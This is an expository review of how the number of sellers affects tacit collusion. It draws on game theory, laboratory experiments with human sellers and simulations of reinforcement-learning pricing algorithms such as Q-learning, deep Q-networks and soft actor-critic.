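Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that players can sustain cooperation even when they meet in pairs, do not know whom they are facing and see only what happens in their own encounters. This can work if anyone who meets a defector defects against every later partner. Those partners then do the same, and defection spreads until cooperation collapses and the original defector suffers along with everyone else.

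The number of defectors can at most double each round, so the collapse takes at least 10 rounds in a group of 1,000 and 20 in a group of a million. The delay grows slowly with group size, but the original defector profits in the meantime. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss 10 rounds away counts for 60% of its value and a loss 20 rounds away for 36%.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* (Wolitzky and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to almost any game, with no records and no communication, but it relies on every player being willing to cooperate. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) allows for some players who always defect. If the number of such players is uncertain in a sufficiently smooth way, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma among anonymous strangers becomes impossible. Even when players can identify one another,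 *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) finds that large groups cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good merely by rewarding contributors, and need a way to punish those who refuse.

Boyd and Richerson (1988) reached a similar conclusion about evolution. In their model, groups form at random, and reciprocators cooperate only as long as enough of the others do. If 10% of the population are reciprocators who insist on full cooperation, a reciprocator in a pair meets another one 10% of the time. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine companions are reciprocators is one in a billion, so reciprocators almost never benefit from their strategy. More tolerant reciprocators would start cooperating more easily, but defectors could then benefit from their cooperation without cooperating themselves. Reciprocity works better in pairs because withdrawing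 cooperation hurts only the defector.

### What software changes

A pricing program that reads every rival's price, keeps a complete log and responds in the next round removes most of the detection problem. It records each price separately, so adding sellers no longer reduces the information about each one. Green and Porter note that their model does not fit an industry in which firms have completely accurate and current data on market shares.

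A price feed shows only posted prices, though. Coupons and private discounts can stay as secret as the ones that worried Stigler, who thought there was no substitute for learning from buyers what they had actually paid. Responding faster can also fail to help if the data remain noisy. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), who showed that as two sellers respond to each other more and more often, collusion through price wars becomes impossible if each shorter interval also gives a noisier reading of what the rival did.

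Better data do not change the reward for undercutting or each seller's doubts about whether the others will cooperate, and they do not confine a price war to the seller that started it. In the standard simulated market, the programs usually see every price from the previous round, so slow detection cannot explain a fall in their prices when another seller joins.

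## What experiments with people show about group size

Many laboratory markets also remove the detection problem, because participants act as sellers who choose a price or a quantity in each round and then see what their rivals chose. The experimenter sets the costs and the demand, so the competitive and monopoly levels are known exactly. People in these markets still collude less as their number grows, and collusion usually fades with far fewer sellers than the 20 or 73 that a discount factor of 0.95 would allow.

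### From two sellers to four

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), groups of two to five people acted as competing sellers and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) put the results of this and other experiments on a common scale, where zero is the profit in the one-round equilibrium. Horstmann reports a profit gain for this experiment of 0.60 with two sellers, 0 with three, 0.07 with four and −0.27 with five. The groups of five produced so much that they earned less than the equilibrium profit.

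Two other studies covered markets of two, three and four firms with price competition and identical goods. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) shuffled the groups after every round, while Davis (2009) kept them fixed. Horstmann also ran his own experiment with differentiated goods, in which participants played 60 rounds and saw every rival's price, output and profit.

| Profit gain | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers |
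|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues: quantity, identical goods | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy: price, identical goods | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Davis: price, identical goods | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Horstmann: price, differentiated goods | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Horstmann: quantity, differentiated goods | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A third seller eliminated nearly all collusion when the goods were identical, but the decline was gradual for differentiated goods, where four sellers competing on price still secured 39% of the possible gain. Horstmann's price markets resemble the standard simulated market, so they are a fairer human comparison for pricing programs than the experiments in which four sellers hardly colluded.

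It is less certain that collusion falls from three sellers to four than from two to three. In Horstmann's thesis, pairs colluded significantly more than groups of three, but he could not distinguish groups of three from groups of four, either in his own experiment or in earlier ones. The later article *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines a meta-analysis with two experiments on 368 participants in total. It reports that collusion falls with each added seller from two to four, under both price and quantity competition and for both equal and unequal firms.

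### Whether more time helps

Larger groups might need more time to reach a high price. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) tested this by running a market in which participants chose quantities for 1,200 rounds. Groups of two and three competed fiercely for the first 25 to 50 rounds, then slowly became collusive.

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) repeated the experiment with six two-seller markets and six four-seller markets. Each round lasted four seconds. Participants did not know how profits depended on output, but they saw what each rival had produced and earned. This information encourages competition at first. All sellers receive the same price, so whoever produces the most earns the most, as long as that price is above cost. Copying the most successful seller therefore pushes output up and everyone's profit down.

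| | 2 sellers | 4 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Total output that maximises joint profit | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Total output in the one-round equilibrium | 66 | 79 |
| Average total output, rounds 1–50 | 74 | 116 |
| Average total output, rounds 801–1,200 | 59 | 89 |

Three of the six pairs learned to hold output at the monopoly level, and the other three settled near the competitive equilibrium. The groups of four also cut their output, but the decline stopped after about 600 rounds with output still above the equilibrium. One group came close to the monopoly level around round 800 and then fell back. In the last 400 rounds, sellers in groups of four earned an average of 222 per round, compared with 392 in the one-round equilibrium. The experiment had too few markets to rule out that some groups of four would eventually collude, but an extra thousand rounds helped pairs far more than groups of four.

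### Holding the payoffs fixed

Adding a seller to a standard quantity market changes the payoffs as well as the number of people who must coordinate. It also moves the collusive and competitive outputs to different parts of the range that participants choose from. Hanaki and Masiliūnas designed an experiment to separate these effects. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and each seller receives a price of

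81 − own output − *w* × (total output of the other sellers)

In the standard version, *w* is 1 for any number of sellers. In the normalised version, *w* is 3 divided by the number of rivals, so the price depends on the rivals' average output. A single rival's output counts three times, so a person with one rival faces the same payoffs as a person with three rivals who each produce that rival's amount.

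In the experiment, 360 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups. The table includes the Friedman index, which is the gain from colluding divided by the gain from defecting.

| | Standard, 2 sellers | Standard, 4 sellers | Normalised, 2 sellers | Normalised, 3 sellers | Normalised, 4 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman index | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Collusive output per seller | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
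| Competitive output per seller | 26.7 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Average output ÷ competitive output | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

As usual, the standard markets seemed more collusive when they had fewer firms, but the normalised markets showed no such effect. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that changes in incentives, or in where the key outputs lie, largely explain why small markets seem more collusive. They recommend that competition authorities pay more attention to incentives than to the number of firms.

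Part of the effect in the standard markets may come from mistakes. Participants there could choose any output from 0 to 50, so someone choosing at random would average 25. That is slightly below the competitive output for two sellers and more than 50% above it for four, so random choices would look mildly collusive in a pair and extremely competitive in a group of four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas show that a model in which people respond to payoffs with some error predicts a number effect in the standard markets and almost none in the normalised ones.

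They also relabelled the outputs in the normalised markets with numbers from 0 to 16, and reversed the labels for half the participants. Many people liked to choose 10, which meant an output of 18 under one labelling and 14 under the other. The labels changed average output by 9% of the competitive level, far more than the number of sellers did.

However, hardly anyone colluded in these markets, even in pairs. Pairs in the normalised markets earned an average of 387 per round, when competition would have earned them 386 and collusion 530, so there was almost no collusion for a third or fourth seller to break down. Even in the standard markets, the effect of group size was a difference between pairs that competed and groups of four that overproduced. The experiment shows that adding sellers does not by itself make competing sellers compete harder, but it is much weaker evidence on whether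 adding sellers breaks down collusion.

Individual choices varied more when there were fewer sellers. The standard deviation of output in the normalised markets was 4.9 with two sellers, 4.2 with three and 3.7 with four. As a result, people in pairs chose an output close to the collusive level in 5.8 of the 20 rounds on average, compared with 4.1 rounds in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. Pairs also chose high outputs more often, so average output did not change.

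Hanaki and Masiliūnas attribute this to what participants experienced. One rival may produce a lot in one round and little in the next, but the average of three rivals is steadier. The lowest permitted output is the best reply when the rivals' average exceeds 21, and the highest is best when it falls below 11. People with one rival faced these situations more often, so they had more reason to try extreme outputs themselves.

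### The parallel with public goods

Isaac and Walker (1988) had found a similar result in a public-goods game, as Hanaki and Masiliūnas point out. Each player divides tokens between a private account and a common pot. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and a token in the pot pays every member of the group a smaller amount. If the pot triples contributions and divides them equally, each token returns 0.75 to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.30 in a group of ten, so a contributor loses more per token in the larger group. Isaac and Walker found that contributions fell significantly when the group grew from four to ten, but not when they kept the return per token constant.

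But that control does not hold all the incentives constant. With a return of 0.30 per token, full cooperation gives each player 1.2 per token in a group of four and 3 in a group of ten. By the formula for the critical discount factor, the threshold for cooperation would fall from 0.78 to 0.26. The larger group has much more to gain from cooperating, which could have hidden any harm its size does to cooperation.

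Later experiments are consistent with this. Martínez-Martínez and Normann summarise a comparison by Nosenzo and colleagues (2015), in which groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low and less when it was high. When the return is low, a small group gains little even if everyone contributes, so extra members improve its prospects most. Diederich and colleagues (2016) divided 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that the larger groups contributed more. Large groups can evidently cooperate better than small ones if each member raises the value of cooperation enough. Adding a seller to a market has the opposite effect, because the sellers share the same customers.

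### Doubt about the other players

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, it can be risky because a player may doubt that the others will cooperate. This doubt is called strategic uncertainty. Martínez-Martínez and Normann extended an existing measure of it from two players to any number, then tested whether it could explain the number effect.

In a dilemma where everyone earns 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, a lone defector might earn 2 and a lone cooperator lose 1. If a player's payoff in all other cases depends on the fraction of the others who cooperate, these four payoffs are the same for any group size. The critical discount factor is then (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5 for both two and nine players.

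Now suppose that each player chooses between the trigger strategy and always defecting, and believes that any other player will choose the trigger strategy with probability *p*. With two players, the trigger strategy earns 1 in every round if the other also chose it. Otherwise it loses 1 in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. Its expected value is

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)

Always defecting earns 2 in the first round if the other player cooperates and nothing after that, which is worth 2*p*. The trigger strategy is therefore the better choice if

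p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

With a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.05, so a player should cooperate even if it thinks the other has only a 5% chance of cooperating. A single loss of 1 is small compared with the possible gain from many rounds of mutual cooperation.

In a group of *N*, the expected payoffs in the first round are the same as before, since they depend only on the average behaviour of the others. But cooperation survives into the second round only if *all* the others chose the trigger strategy, which happens with probability *p* to the power *N* − 1. The condition becomes

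p ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1))

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also calculate how patient players must be if they think each of the others is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| Players | Critical discount factor | Lowest *p* at which cooperating pays, δ = 0.95 | Discount factor needed if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 23% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 37% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.97 |
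| 9 | 0.50 | 69% | 0.996 |

The temptation to abandon established cooperation is the same in every row, but the confidence in others that a player needs to start cooperating rises steeply with group size. If each of eight other players independently cooperates with probability one half, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 256.

In the main experiment, 72 people played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with new groups for each game. A game lasted a minute on average and could end at any moment. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and they saw what share of their group was cooperating but not which members were. The games used the payoffs described above and two variants, one in which a lone defector gained more and one in which a lone cooperator lost more.

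Cooperation still fell sharply as groups grew. People cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% of the time in groups of nine, and each added player lowered cooperation by nearly five percentage points on average. Full cooperation was fairly common in groups of two or three and almost unknown in larger ones. Only the small groups cooperated more with experience. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three.

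The experiment did not measure what people believed about one another, so the role of strategic uncertainty is inferred from the constant threshold. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite similar results from Boczoń and colleagues (2024), who compared groups of two, four and ten. In that study, letting players talk improved cooperation, as we would expect if doubt about the others was the obstacle.

### Why the two results are compatible

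Hanaki and Masiliūnas kept the payoffs fixed and found that group size had no effect on average output, while Martínez-Martínez and Normann used a similar design and found a large effect. The most likely explanation is that increasing group size can reduce cooperation only where small groups cooperate to begin with. Pairs cooperated more than half the time in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's study, but barely at all in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's.

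People had different reasons to cooperate in the two kinds of game. The quantity markets had a fixed length, so collusion was not an equilibrium for selfish players. In the dilemma games, nobody knew when play would stop, so cooperation was an equilibrium at every group size. Participants also played 21 dilemma games and could learn from one to the next.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann's variants support this reading. When they increased the reward for a lone defector, people cooperated less at every group size, and the effect of group size was no longer statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 70 people, participants could choose any degree of cooperation between none and full, which is more like choosing an output than making a yes-or-no decision. Cooperation was much lower, and each added player reduced it by only about one percentage point.

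An older price experiment also suggests that group size matters even when incentives are held fixed. Dolbear and colleagues (1968) made a seller's profit depend on the average price of its rivals, which kept the Friedman index at 1.25 for both two and four sellers. According to Horstmann's figures, pairs had a profit gain of 0.30 and groups of four had −0.20. Martínez-Martínez and Normann caution that the experiment is hard to compare with others, partly because its length was uncertain and some participants had incomplete information about payoffs.

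These experiments suggest that part of the effect of group size in ordinary markets comes from changing incentives, and that another part remains when incentives are constant and small groups are able to cooperate. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's advice to competition authorities goes further than their evidence, because there was so little collusion in their markets.

### What talking changes

If people in larger groups fail to cooperate because they doubt one another, talking should help even when it is non-binding and doesn't change the payoffs. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested this with 168 students in markets of two, four, six and eight sellers of identical goods. Sellers chose prices from 0 to 100 and had no production costs, and the seller with the lowest price served all the buyers. Most groups first played at least 20 rounds without communicating, then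 played a second part in which they could exchange typed messages for one minute before each round.

| Sellers | Average selling price, silent | Average selling price, with chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Competition would bring the price to 0 or 1, and full collusion would bring it to 100, so each price is roughly the percentage of the possible gain that the sellers captured. Talking raised the price in all 24 markets. Larger groups still did worse than smaller ones, but eight sellers who could talk did slightly better than two who could not.

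The critical discount factor predicts these prices poorly. After the twentieth round, each part continued with a probability of 5/6 per round, which served as the discount factor. Sellers of identical goods need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n* to sustain collusion, so it was an equilibrium for two and four sellers, only just for six, and not for eight. Yet four sellers who did not talk charged close to nothing, although they could have sustained a high price. Eight sellers who talked averaged 55, although in theory they could not sustain a high price. People's expectations of one another mattered more than whether the high price was an equilibrium.

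Talking helped groups of four the most. Pairs already colluded fairly well in silence and had less to gain, while groups of six and eight could not fully keep to their agreements. The evidence is limited, since there were only six markets of each size. The increase for four sellers was only marginally significantly different from that for two, and not significantly different from those for six and eight. If the pattern holds in real industries, it could help explain why the cartels that authorities uncover often have more than a few members. Two or three firms may earn enough from tacit collusion that an illegal agreement isn't worth the risk.

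In 14 of the 24 markets, every seller charged 100 in the first round with chat. In five markets, sellers repeatedly took turns charging 99 while the rest charged 100, and nobody broke these agreements. Some sellers in other markets cheated, but their rivals often complained, accepted an apology and went back to the high price. The price slipped from 100 to 99 in 21 cases, and in ten of them it fell no further in the next round.

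One market with eight sellers shows why this was harder in a larger group. All eight charged 100 for twelve rounds, until one cut its price to 99. The others threatened to retaliate but agreed to try again. More sellers cheated in each of the next few rounds, and the group argued about whether to punish them. One seller warned, "this is your last chance before i start hitting 0". Two sellers then set a price of zero, but it was too late to restore the agreement, and prices averaged 38 for the remaining seven rounds. Everyone wanted somebody to enforce it, but doing so meant giving up profit, and sellers were more tempted to cheat when they saw others go unpunished.

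Communication has eliminated the effect of group size in some experimental markets where participants choose how much to produce. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite experiments by Waichman and colleagues (2014) and Fonseca and colleagues (2018) in which even the larger groups colluded once they could communicate.

Talking can also affect prices after the conversation ends. Fonseca and Normann let six additional groups of four talk in the first part of the experiment, then switched the chat off. These groups still kept an average price of 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked, although the difference was again at the edge of statistical significance. Another six groups played both parts without talking, and their average price rose only from 3 to 6, so practice alone does not explain the result.

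## Prices set by learning algorithms as sellers are added

Pricing programs in simulations cannot talk to one another, but they can play for a million rounds, and researchers can inspect everything they have learned. Lee notes that, with few exceptions, research on learning programs concerns two sellers, so the evidence on larger markets comes from a handful of studies.

### How Q-learning sets a price

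A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores. Each row is a state, which in the standard simulated market means the prices all the sellers charged in the last round. Each column is a price the program could charge now. Each score estimates the total discounted profit the program will earn if it charges that price in that state and then always chooses the price with the highest score. At the start, the program has no information about demand or its rivals.

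Each round has four steps:

1. The program finds the row for last round's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest score in that row, but sometimes it picks a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and the prices its rivals charged, which together with its own price form the next state.
4. It updates the one score it has just used.

The update rule is

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × [profit + δ × highest score in the next state]

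Here δ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one round's experience moves the score. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95 and α to 0.15 in their main experiment.

Suppose two sellers have each been charging 1.92, and one seller's program tries 1.66. It earns 0.41 in that round instead of 0.34. If the rival tends to respond with a low price, the highest score in the next state might be only 6.0, so the estimated value of the cut from this round is 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.11. If the old score for the cut was 6.8, which is the value of earning 0.34 forever, the new score is 0.85 × 6.8 + 0.15 × 6.11 = 6.70. After enough such rounds, undercutting has a lower score than staying at 1.92, even though the program was never told that rivals retaliate.

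Without these random choices, called exploration, the program would never learn what most prices earn. Calvano and colleagues make the probability of a random choice fall over time, to e^(−βt) in round *t*. With their main value for β, 0.000004, all choices are random at the start, about two-thirds after 100,000 rounds, and 2% after a million.

Programs cannot learn to collude while their rivals are still choosing prices mostly at random. Hettich explains that a program does best by undercutting when its rivals have no stable strategy. Prices therefore tend to fall towards the competitive level first, and rise only as the programs make fewer random choices.

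### How the table grows

With 15 possible prices, *n* sellers can produce 15^*n* combinations of last round's prices, and each combination needs 15 scores, one for each possible price. Every added seller makes the table of scores 15 times larger.

| Sellers | States | Scores in the table | Average visits to an out-of-the-way score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 3,375 | about 20 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 50,625 | about 1 |
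| 4 | 50,625 | 759,375 | about 0.05 |

For ten sellers, the table would need more than 8 trillion scores.

The last column shows how often a program updates a score that it reaches only by chance, when every seller chose at random in the last round and the program chooses at random again now. Calvano and colleagues give a figure of 20 updates for two sellers. With the same exploration schedule, the same calculation gives about one update per score for three sellers and one update for every twenty scores for four. A score retains 85% of its arbitrary starting value after one update, but only about 3% or 4% after 20. With four sellers, the scores for most possible situations therefore reflect almost no experience. Scores for the prices the programs usually charge reflect more, because the programs update them far more often.

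### Why learners unsettle one another

A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will, under certain conditions, eventually find the best policy. That guarantee no longer holds when several programs learn at once, because each program's environment includes rivals that keep changing their behavior. A price that earns a good profit now may earn a poor one in the same state 10,000 rounds later.

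Each added seller is another source of change in the conditions the others are learning under. If every seller explores by setting a random price in 5% of rounds, a single rival follows its learned strategy in 95% of rounds. Three rivals all do so in 86% of rounds, and nine rivals in 63%. A random low price from any seller also puts the others in the same state as a deliberate price cut would.

Theorists have studied this instability in idealised games. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) cites evidence that when agents explore little, adding more of them makes chaotic learning, in which choices never settle down, more likely. According to *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023), stability depends on how many others each agent interacts with. A ring of agents who interact only with their neighbours can grow indefinitely without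 becoming less stable, but heavily connected groups may fail to settle even when they are small. The standard simulated market is heavily connected, because every seller competes with every other.

More exploration can restore stability. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) proves that with enough exploration, agents settle on a unique equilibrium in any game, and the amount required depends on the size of the game and the number of players. This does little to help sellers keep prices high, because a program has an incentive to undercut rivals that keep exploring heavily.

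Simulated sellers usually settle on a stable pricing strategy. Calvano and colleagues counted a run as settled once the best price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and more than 99.9% of their two-seller runs met that test. The instability mainly affects which prices the programs settle on.

### Q-learning with two to four sellers

Calvano and colleagues found that learning algorithms achieved a profit gain of 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. They attribute the high prices to learned punishments, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes this explanation. In a similar price market, Horstmann's participants did almost as well as the algorithms with two or three sellers but clearly worse with four. However, the participants had only 60 rounds to learn, while the algorithms had hundreds of thousands.

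If all the sellers charged the same constant price, these profit gains would correspond to prices of about 1.77, 1.66 and 1.63, which are 20%, 21% and 22% above the competitive price for the same number of sellers. Adding sellers lowered prices but hardly changed the percentage overcharge. The profit gain fell because larger groups have much more to gain from full collusion, and the programs captured a smaller share of it.

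Some of the decline also came from keeping the exploration schedule fixed as the table grew. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore for longer and lowered the learning rate to match, the profit gain rose from 0.64 to nearly 0.75. This removed about half of the drop from two sellers to three without changing the market.

Hettich repeated the Q-learning simulations and found a much steeper decline, from 0.67 with two sellers to 0.30 with three and 0.27 with four. He attributes the lower two-seller figure to starting values. Calvano and colleagues set each price's starting score to the profits it would earn against rivals choosing at random, while Hettich set every score to zero. All profits in this market are positive, so the first price a program tries in a state scores higher than all the untried ones, and the program keeps choosing it until it finds a better one through exploration.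 This should matter more with three or four sellers, whose programs rarely revisit most states.

However, Werner (2025) obtained similar outcomes from two sets of starting values in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*. His sellers chose from only six prices, so their tables were small and the programs had many chances to overwrite the starting values. His result makes Hettich's explanation less likely, but does not rule it out for much larger tables.

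Less exploration may also explain part of the gap. Under Hettich's schedule, each program would make about 119,000 random choices, fewer than half of the 250,000 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. His runs also stopped after a million rounds whether or not the strategies had settled. Since more exploration clearly helped three sellers in the original study, too little could have hurt his larger markets. Hettich did not rerun those markets with the original starting values or schedule, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain.

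### Up to ten sellers with deep Q-networks

To study larger markets, Hettich replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network. The network takes last round's prices as input and calculates a score for each of the 15 possible prices. It has about 1,650 adjustable numbers with two sellers and needs only 32 more for each added seller. Adjusting any of these numbers changes the scores for many combinations of prices at once, so the program can apply what it learns from one combination to similar ones it has never encountered.

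Neural networks can become unstable when they learn from their own estimates, so the method includes safeguards. At every step, each program learns from 32 rounds drawn at random from its last 5,000. It takes the next-state scores from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 100 rounds. Hettich's programs maximise average profit per round instead of a discounted total, so they give profits in the distant future as much weight as profits today.

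Two such programs began raising their prices after about 20,000 rounds and reached a profit gain of 0.63 by the end of a 100,000-round run. Ordinary Q-learning took about 850,000 rounds to settle in a comparable setting. With three sellers the profit gain was 0.30, and with four or more it was below 0.20. Hettich concludes that collusion disappears with seven or more sellers, whereas *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) describes profits with ten sellers as still slightly above the competitive level. Hettich ran only ten simulations for each market size, too few to tell us much about such small differences. Larger networks and runs of 500,000 rounds did not significantly raise the profit gain in large markets.

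Changing what the programs observed did raise it. Hettich had noticed that two trained sellers responded to the level of last round's prices and to whether anyone had defected, but not to which seller had charged which price. He therefore gave each network only the average, lowest and highest of last round's prices.

| Profit gain | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
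| Calvano and colleagues: Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.56 | – |
| Hettich: Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 | – |
| Hettich: deep Q-network, every price | 0.63 | 0.30 | under 0.20 | under 0.20 |
| Hettich: deep Q-network, three summary figures | above 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The summary consists of three numbers, however many sellers there are. Hettich suggests that this means the network does not have to distinguish an important price cut from a small fluctuation. A list of individual prices is repetitive, because four sellers can produce 50,625 price combinations but only 3,060 if it does not matter who charged what. The profit gain still fell as sellers were added, and again dropped below 0.20 beyond five sellers.

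The two-seller figure of 0.63 depends on Hettich's settings. He searched for a learning rate and a memory size that gave two sellers a profit gain close to that of ordinary Q-learning, then used the same values for larger markets. With a much smaller memory, the programs stayed near the competitive price. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) also put pairs of deep Q-networks in a market with logit demand, and these ended near the competitive price, although ordinary Q-learning had a profit gain of about 0.6. If two sellers do not collude, adding a third cannot reduce collusion. Settings chosen for two sellers may also work poorly for ten, which could make collusion seem to fade faster than it would with settings suited to the larger market.

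### A third seller that follows a rule

Hettich also tested whether a third seller lowers profits because it is another competitor or because it learns. He put two deep Q-networks in a market with a seller that always charged the lowest price from the previous round, a rule popular among Amazon sellers. The two learners had a profit gain of 0.73, compared with 0.30 when all three sellers were learning.

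A seller that follows a fixed pricing rule makes the market more complicated but no less predictable, so the learning algorithms can treat its behavior as part of demand. Hettich concludes that collusion could arise in a market with many sellers when only two or three of them use learning algorithms and the rest follow simple rules or rarely change their prices.

This rule is unusually favourable to collusion, though. The third seller never undercuts, and it matches any price cut one round later, which makes undercutting less profitable for the learners. A third seller with a fixed low price would also be predictable, but it would take customers from the other two whenever they raised their prices.

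### Newer learning methods

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more recent method, soft actor-critic. One neural network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price is in the long run. A second network, the actor, turns last round's prices into a probability distribution from which the program draws its next price. The program can choose any price within a range, and it learns to explore less when the best price is already clear. Like Hettich's deep Q-networks, these programs maximise average profit without discounting future profits.

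After 50,000 rounds, the mean profit gain was about 0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three. Frick did not have to adjust the exploration settings for the third seller. With four sellers, profit gains were lower and learning was slower: a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 rounds.

The decline is gentle partly because the starting point is low. Two sellers that picked every price at random from the permitted range would have a profit gain of at least 0.30, so the average is weak evidence about coordination. Frick therefore checked whether a seller would gain by undercutting the others once learning had stopped. Undercutting brought no gain in 36% of tests with two sellers and 30% of tests with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

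In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) found that simulated prices were no lower with five sellers than with three. They used two learning methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation, and prices were above the competitive level in every run. Hiding rivals' prices from each program made little difference.

But average prices in these markets were often above the monopoly level, where a further increase lowers joint profit. Prices also varied more with five sellers, which significantly reduced earnings. Profits could therefore show an effect of the number of sellers that average prices do not. The study had no two-seller markets, so it could not detect the drop from two sellers to three, which is the largest in most other simulations. It also ran each setting only five times.

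Some sellers seemed to coordinate in a way that an average price does not show. When all buyers went to the cheapest seller, two of three sellers would price themselves out of the market at 2.00 while the third charged about the monopoly price of 1.50 and sold to every buyer. Prices moved in cycles, rising step by step and then falling back.

### People and programs in the same market

Calvano and colleagues' programs and Horstmann's participants faced similar but not identical markets. Werner compared people and Q-learning programs directly by putting them in the same market. Two or three sellers offered identical goods to 60 simulated buyers, who each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was no more than 4. Sellers had no costs and could charge any whole number from 0 to 5. The monopoly price was 4, and Werner used 1 as the competitive price. The human participants played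 three games, each against different rivals, and every round had a 95% chance of being followed by another.

| Average market price | 2 sellers | 3 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learning programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two programs charged almost exactly the monopoly price, well above what two people charged. Adding a third seller reduced collusion more among programs, whose price fell by 1.72, than among experienced people, whose price fell by only 0.44. In three-seller markets, the programs charged more than people did in the first two games, but by the third game there was no significant difference.

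How much the programs' prices fell with a third seller depends partly on how Werner chose their settings. For each market size, he used the learning rate and exploration schedule that produced the best-performing program. The chosen schedules imply about 100 million random choices with two sellers and 1.6 million with three. He reports that prices also fell with a third seller under other settings. Across the full range of settings he tested, 53% of the three-seller programs learned to always charge the competitive price, while practically none of the two-seller programs did.

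Werner then let people play against the best program, which no longer learned during the experiment. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 in the last round, and 1 if anyone had deviated. Once everyone had charged 1, it went back to 4.

| Average price over all three games | No programs | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
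| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

A person can exploit this strategy by charging 3 whenever the program returns to 4, and 1 in the following round. Against one program, this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, while cooperating at 4 earns 120 every round. Against two programs, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, while cooperating earns 80. Adding a third seller therefore makes exploitation more profitable than cooperation, although the program's strategy is essentially the same.

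Werner estimates that 61% of people always cooperated when facing one program and 48% did so when facing two. About 29% exploited the programs in both cases, so people responded only partly to the change in incentives. Many of the others facing two programs charged a price of 1.

Prices were lowest when two people faced one program. To bring the program back to the high price and keep it there, both people had to charge 1 in the same round and then both charge 4. Most pairs never managed this, and their prices stayed close to 1.

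### Why impatience does not explain the decline

In all the simulations with Q-learning tables, the programs gave future profits enough weight for collusion to be an equilibrium. Their discount factor was 0.95, far above the minimum required, which in Werner's market, for example, is 0.40 with two sellers and 0.63 with three. The programs that Hettich and Frick trained to maximise average profit do not discount the future at all. High prices could have lasted at every market size, but the programs often failed to learn how to sustain them.

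The results of changing the learning process support this explanation. With three sellers and the same demand, longer exploration raised the profit gain from 0.64 to about 0.75 in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. In Hettich's simulations, summarising last round's prices raised the profit gain from 0.30 to 0.57. Neither change affected what a seller could earn by undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also explains in theory how Q-learning sellers can lock in prices above the competitive level, and its model allows for any number of firms.

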